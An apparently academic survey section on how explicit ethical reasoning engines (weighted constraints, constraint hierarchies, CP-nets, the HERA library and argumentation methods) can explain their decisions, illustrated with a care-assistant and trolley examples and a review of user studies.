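A safer use of learned tables is to check handwritten ones. A hospital could learn a table from its nurses' answers and compare it with the official rules row by row. A difference might mean that the rules omit something, that the nurses have picked up a bad habit, or that the program had too few answers to learn that row. Someone would have to find out which before changing anything.

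## Do these engines explain their decisions?

Researchers often defend constraints and CP-nets as a form of reasoning that people can follow. Greene and colleagues claim that an agent needs an internal representation of ethical principles, and an engine to reason with them, to explain its behaviour to others. Loreggia and colleagues warn that a system that learned its ethics from examples may be unable to explain why it judges one action more ethical than another. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* uses CP-nets because they are "graphical and intuitive".

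An ethical engine may not be enough for an agent to explain its decisions, even if it is necessary. Decisions can be hard to follow even when the notation is easy to read. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) says that several systems that use explicit rules can justify their reasoning, but that the derivations "can be complex to follow".

Whether an engine explains its decisions also depends on what someone wants to know. Suppose the care assistant asked a patient about a missed dose and sent the clinic a short note.

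| Kind of explanation | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Trace | How did the engine arrive at the note? |
| Contrast | Why did it send the note and not the whole record? |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the decision? |
| Justification | Why does sending the whole record have a privacy cost of 6? |

An engine can work out a trace, a contrast or a counterfactual from its encoded principles. A justification has to come from outside them.

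### Weighted constraints

In the missed-dose example, a few lines are enough to give the trace, the contrast and one counterfactual. The penalties for safety, privacy and burden are (0, 6, 0) for the whole record, (1, 1, 3) for the note and (2, 2, 2) for an agreed weekly summary. With equal weights, the note has the lowest total, 5. Its penalty is 1 higher than the record's on safety and 3 higher on burden, but 5 lower on privacy. The record would win if safety had a weight above 2.

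With dozens of constraints, a full list of costs would make the important ones hard to find. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to give shorter explanations of why one value was chosen over another, for problems that several agents solve together, such as scheduling meetings. In the paper's example, the chosen value of a feature costs 1 under each of two constraints, while the alternative costs 2 under one and 3 under the other. The full explanation compares totals of 2 and 5. The shorter one mentions only the alternative's cost of 3, which already exceeds the chosen value's total. To find the shortest explanation, the program adds up the alternative's costs from the largest down and stops when the sum reaches the chosen value's total.

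With this method, the care assistant can explain why it didn't send the record by citing only the record's privacy penalty of 6, which already exceeds the note's total of 5. To explain why it didn't send the summary, it has to cite all three of the summary's penalties, because any two add up to only 4.

The method changes only the features that the user asks about, which can make an alternative look worse than it is. In the earlier branch-and-bound example, the penalties were 4 for failing to ask, 5 for withholding the record and 2 for naming the patient. The best outcome was to ask and share a named record, for a total of 2. Suppose the patient wants to know why the assistant asked. Changing only that feature gives a named record shared without consent, which a hard constraint forbids. But the assistant could also have shared an unnamed record without asking, for a total of 4. A fair contrast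 would use this outcome, but the engine has to solve the problem again with "don't ask" fixed to find it.

Rachmut and colleagues prove that their method can always find an explanation if no change to k or fewer features would improve the decision and the question covers at most k features. If the question covers more than k features, the user's alternative may have a lower total than the engine's decision. The user has then exposed a bad decision, which is useful if the engine relies on local search and can't guarantee the best outcome.

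Hatschka and colleagues encode duties as weak constraints in answer set programming. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026) reports that no method is specifically tailored to explaining why a result is optimal under these constraints. It suggests adding a constraint that requires a lower penalty, then explaining why the program has no solution. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025) takes a similar approach to ordinary optimization problems. When a user proposes an alternative, the method looks for an *irreducible infeasible set*, a group of constraints that cannot all hold but could if any one were removed. It then draws the reasons as a graph. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) gives this kind of explanation as text, in a dialogue with the user.

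None of these methods can explain why violating privacy has a cost of 6, because the engine stores only the number. Designers could attach a record of who set each cost, when and on what grounds. The engine could display this record on request, but the justification would come from the designers. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* counts design documents that set out a robot's rules as one form of transparency, alongside explanations that people extract after a decision. If a program learned the cost from past cases, the record could show only that the number fits those cases.

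### Constraint hierarchies

A constraint hierarchy gives a shorter contrastive explanation than a weighted engine. When safety is on the top level, the assistant sends the whole record rather than the note because the record has a safety cost of 0 and the note has a safety cost of 1. The counterfactual is also simple, since the assistant would have sent the note if privacy had been on top.

But an explanation that names only the deciding level leaves out the losses on the levels below. Here the assistant accepted a privacy penalty of 6 instead of 1 to improve safety by one point. A patient told only that "safety came first" would miss the fact they would be most likely to object to, so the explanation should list those losses too.

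Explaining why one option beat another becomes harder when norms on the same level are combined by Copeland scores, because a third option can decide which of the two wins. In such a case, "We sent the note because the summary was also available" would be true, but few patients would accept it as a reason.

### CP-nets

A CP-net gives a clear trace of how the engine found its best outcome, because each choice corresponds to one row of a table. Counterfactuals are also easy to work out. For example, if the assistant hadn't been able to ask for consent, a different row for sharing would have applied, and the assistant would have withheld the record.

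Explaining why one outcome is better than another can be much harder. If the two differ in a single feature, one row of a preference table is enough. Otherwise, the proof is a chain of worsening flips, which may be very long. Suppose a nurse wants to know why sharing an unnamed record after asking for consent is better than sharing a named record without asking. The proof takes four flips, and the assistant withholds the record in all three intermediate outcomes, although it shares the record in both outcomes the nurse asked about. The nurse would probably find it clearer to see a list of the tables each outcome breaks. The first breaks only the naming table, and the second breaks the consent and sharing tables. But such a list doesn't always show which outcome is better.

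For instance, the net doesn't rank a named notice sent after asking for consent against an anonymous notice sent without asking. The first goes against the preferences in the sharing and naming tables, and the second goes against those in the consent table. No chain connects the two notices, but the engine can still prove that the net leaves them unranked by giving two sets of weights that each match every preference in the net but favor different notices.

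If the engine sends the named notice anyway because it settles consent first in its search, the only true explanation is the search order. That order shows how the engine made the choice, but it isn't an ethical reason for it.

### Sufficient and necessary reasons

HERA, the Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent, is a software library that evaluates actions under ethical principles written as logical formulas. Each principle gives a yes-or-no verdict, as a hard constraint does. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (Lindner and Möllney, 2019) adds a way to extract the reasons for a verdict from the same formulas.

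In one example, a runaway trolley will kill person 1 unless a bystander pulls a lever, which would send it towards person 2 instead. Under HERA's *do-no-harm principle*, an action is permissible if it causes no bad consequence. An action counts as causing a result if the result would not have happened without it. HERA treats refraining as an action that never causes anything, so the principle permits refraining and forbids pulling the lever.

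If the bystander refrains, person 1 dies and person 2 survives. Refraining is permissible if both of these conditions hold:

- refraining doesn't cause person 1's death, or that death isn't bad;
- refraining doesn't cause person 2's survival, or that survival isn't bad.

A *sufficient reason* is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the verdict. Taking one part of each condition gives four candidates:

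| Facts that would guarantee permission | True here? |
|---|---|
| Refraining causes neither person 1's death nor person 2's survival | yes |
| Refraining doesn't cause person 1's death, and person 2's survival isn't bad | yes |
| Person 1's death isn't bad, and refraining doesn't cause person 2's survival | no |
| Neither person 1's death nor person 2's survival is bad | no |

HERA reports the two that are true. (The published formulas for the other two contain misprints, but these don't affect the result.)

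A *necessary reason* is a smallest condition that must hold for the verdict to stand. Both conditions in the list above are necessary. HERA simplifies the first to "refraining doesn't cause person 1's death", since person 1's death is certainly bad. This condition is also part of both sufficient reasons, so HERA can explain in one line that refraining is permissible because it does not cause person 1's death. A necessary part of a sufficient reason is the third type of reason, which Lindner and Möllney adapt from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes.

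The same method works on the care assistant's hard constraints. One forbids sharing a named record without asking, and the other allows a name only on a shared record. Suppose the assistant considers sharing a named record without asking. The sufficient reason for forbidding this is that the record includes the patient's name and the assistant hasn't asked. Sharing isn't part of this reason, because the constraints forbid including the name without asking, whether or not the assistant shares the record. Both facts in the reason are necessary, so the assistant can fix the problem by asking or by removing the name.

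A one-line reason doesn't always exist. If pulling the lever would kill two people, either death is enough to forbid it, so neither is necessary for the verdict. The engine then has to report that the bystander would need to avoid causing either death. Extracting reasons can also be slow. Lindner and Möllney needed several minutes on a desktop computer to explain a verdict under the doctrine of double effect, a more complicated principle.

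These explanations provide contrasts and counterfactuals but little justification. "Refraining doesn't cause the death" follows from the designers' decision that refraining never causes anything, which many people would dispute. HERA's version of deontology permits an action if the designers haven't marked it as bad, so its explanation that refraining "is not morally bad" only repeats their input. Lindner and Möllney also cite the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of visiting a friend in hospital. The visit satisfies the principle because it does no harm, but that is a poor reason for going, and a good explanation would mention care for the friend.

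### How a stronger norm overrides a weaker one

Suppose a driver expects that overtaking an obstructed car is required, but the engine forbids it because a stronger norm applies. Fungwacharakorn, Tsushima and colleagues (2024), in *An Argumentative Approach for Explaining Preemption in Soft-Constraint Based Norms*, explain such cases as a dispute in which each side brings up another fact. Their example has three norms, from strongest to weakest:

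1. Don't overtake a car that is in a danger zone.
2. Overtake a car that appears obstructed.
3. In general, don't overtake.

When the car ahead appears obstructed and is in a danger zone, the method first works out the verdict for every subset of these two facts. For each subset, it keeps as many norms as it can without contradiction, giving priority to the stronger ones.

| Facts considered | Norms kept | Verdict |
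|---|---|---|
| none | all three | don't overtake |
| danger zone | all three | don't overtake |
| obstructed | 1 and 2 | overtake |
| danger zone and obstructed | 1 and 3 | don't overtake |

Each row is an argument. One argument *attacks* another if it uses all of the other's facts plus at least one more and reaches a different verdict. To keep the dispute short, the method leaves out an attack if the attacker's verdict could be reached by adding only some of the extra facts. Here, "obstructed" attacks the argument with no facts, and the argument with both facts attacks "obstructed".

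In words, the explanation starts from the general norm against overtaking. An opponent objects that the car appears obstructed, so the driver should overtake. The reply is that the car is also in a danger zone, so the driver still shouldn't overtake. Someone who expected the opposite verdict can see which fact defeated their argument, but the explanation doesn't justify ranking danger above obstruction.

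Fungwacharakorn and colleagues prove that an obligatory or forbidden action always has an explanation if two conditions hold, which they together call *local optimality*. First, the engine must prefer one set of norms to another on a level only if the preferred set contains all the norms in the other and at least one more. Second, every largest consistent selection of norms and facts must settle whether the action is right.

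The method can also explain false verdicts. Suppose the danger-zone and obstruction norms are the only ones and share a level. When both facts are present, overtaking is neither obligatory nor forbidden, but the method produces one explanation for why it is obligatory and another for why it is forbidden. An engine should therefore establish the verdict first and generate a dispute only for that verdict.

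The method also can't explain why an action is *not* obligatory. The reason may be that the norms deliberately permit a choice or that they conflict. The method treats each norm as either kept or broken, so it doesn't cover graded penalties such as the care assistant's privacy scores. The number of arguments can also grow quickly, because ten relevant facts have 1,024 possible subsets.

### Do people understand the explanations?

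Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, extended HERA's method to plans and tested explanations on people. They recruited 300 participants online and kept 245 for analysis, after excluding anyone who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30. (The published group sizes add up to 242.)

Each participant read about a trolley that will kill five people unless a man diverts it towards one. They also read a robot's verdict on pulling the lever, with a reason based on one of three principles:

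- utilitarianism: five saved lives are better than one;
- deontology: pulling a lever is not inherently bad;
- do no harm: pulling the lever would cause the one person's death.

The participants then predicted how the same robot would judge pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that threatens five people.

Participants who had read the utilitarian reason thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing than participants who had read either of the other reasons did. They seem to have used the reasons and not just the verdicts, because some of those in the utilitarian and deontological groups had read the same verdict, that the man may pull the lever, and still made different predictions. Half of the explanations also covered refraining, but this made no statistically significant difference.

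This is encouraging but limited evidence. Every group received an explanation, so the study doesn't measure how much the explanations helped. It compares average ratings and doesn't report how many people predicted the robot's judgement correctly. Because the deontological explanation covered only levers, participants who read it had to guess whether the robot considers pushing someone inherently bad. They probably relied on their own moral views, which would mislead them about an engine whose designers had unusual ones.

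The system Krarup and colleagues describe also lets users choose the principle behind an explanation. In their example, a train conductor asks why the system advised against pulling the lever and gets an answer based on the do-no-harm principle. The conductor asks again under utilitarianism, which permits pulling the lever, and then pulls it. Comparing principles may help people understand a disagreement, but it also lets them look for one that permits what they already want to do. A hospital might let nurses compare principles but not change the one that governs a decision.

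There is less evidence about soft constraints. In Rachmut and colleagues' user study, people preferred shorter explanations to longer ones, but this doesn't show that they understood the shorter ones better. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) points out that a longer explanation may use constraints more familiar to the reader. A test with real users on Sudoku puzzles suggests that the paper's method can learn which explanations people prefer. Neither study is about ethics.

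Searches of arXiv found no method for explaining CP-net results and no user study of such explanations, though work may exist elsewhere. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues did not test their disputes on users, and Krarup and colleagues did not measure trust. Searches also found no study that tests whether explanations lead people to trust an ethical engine when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

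A fairly inexpensive study could test whether explanations help nurses catch faulty decisions. Researchers could show nurses a set of decisions, some from an engine with a reversed penalty or a missing parent in a preference table, and compare how many of the faulty ones they catch with and without explanations. Explanations that made the nurses more confident but no better at finding faults would be harmful.

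### When a language model supplies the inputs

Munir and colleagues describe their system for judging conflicts on Reddit as explainable because its solver, Z3, provides the variables that led to each verdict. Z3's trace covers only the last step, after GPT-5.1 has reduced each comment to four yes-or-no features and the ratings that determine its weight. The trace can show that the comments alleging harm outweighed the others, but not why GPT-5.1 classified a comment as alleging harm.

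Human reviewers compared GPT-5.1's readings of 400 comments with their own and agreed with 81%. In 10% the justification was insufficient, in 7% GPT-5.1 wrongly attributed something to the original poster, and in 2% there were other problems. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that Z3 cannot repair incorrect readings, and its trace looks equally orderly whether the readings are right or wrong. GPT-5.1 also writes up to two sentences of reasoning about each comment. A reviewer can compare this reasoning with the comment, but it may not describe how the model reached its answers.

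Even the researchers' explanation of a verdict doesn't match their rules. The forum had cleared a poster who called someone a creep and slammed a door, but the system found the poster at fault. Munir and colleagues attribute the change to avoidable harm and insufficient empathy and repair. Under their rules, however, a poster is at fault whenever the harm was intentional, regardless of empathy or apology. The verdict therefore depended on harm and on intent, which they don't mention. They also point out that the person was described as autistic, which none of the four features records.

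A language model that puts a solver's reasons into words could include reasons the solver didn't use. Designers can guard against this by checking that every reason in the text corresponds to a constraint in the solver's output.

Errors in the inputs are harder to catch. Suppose a language model misreads a patient's message, "I'll think about it", as consent, and the care assistant's engine then shares the patient's record. The engine can accurately report that it acted on a record of consent, even though that input was wrong. The explanation should therefore quote the message so that the patient or a nurse can check the model's interpretation.
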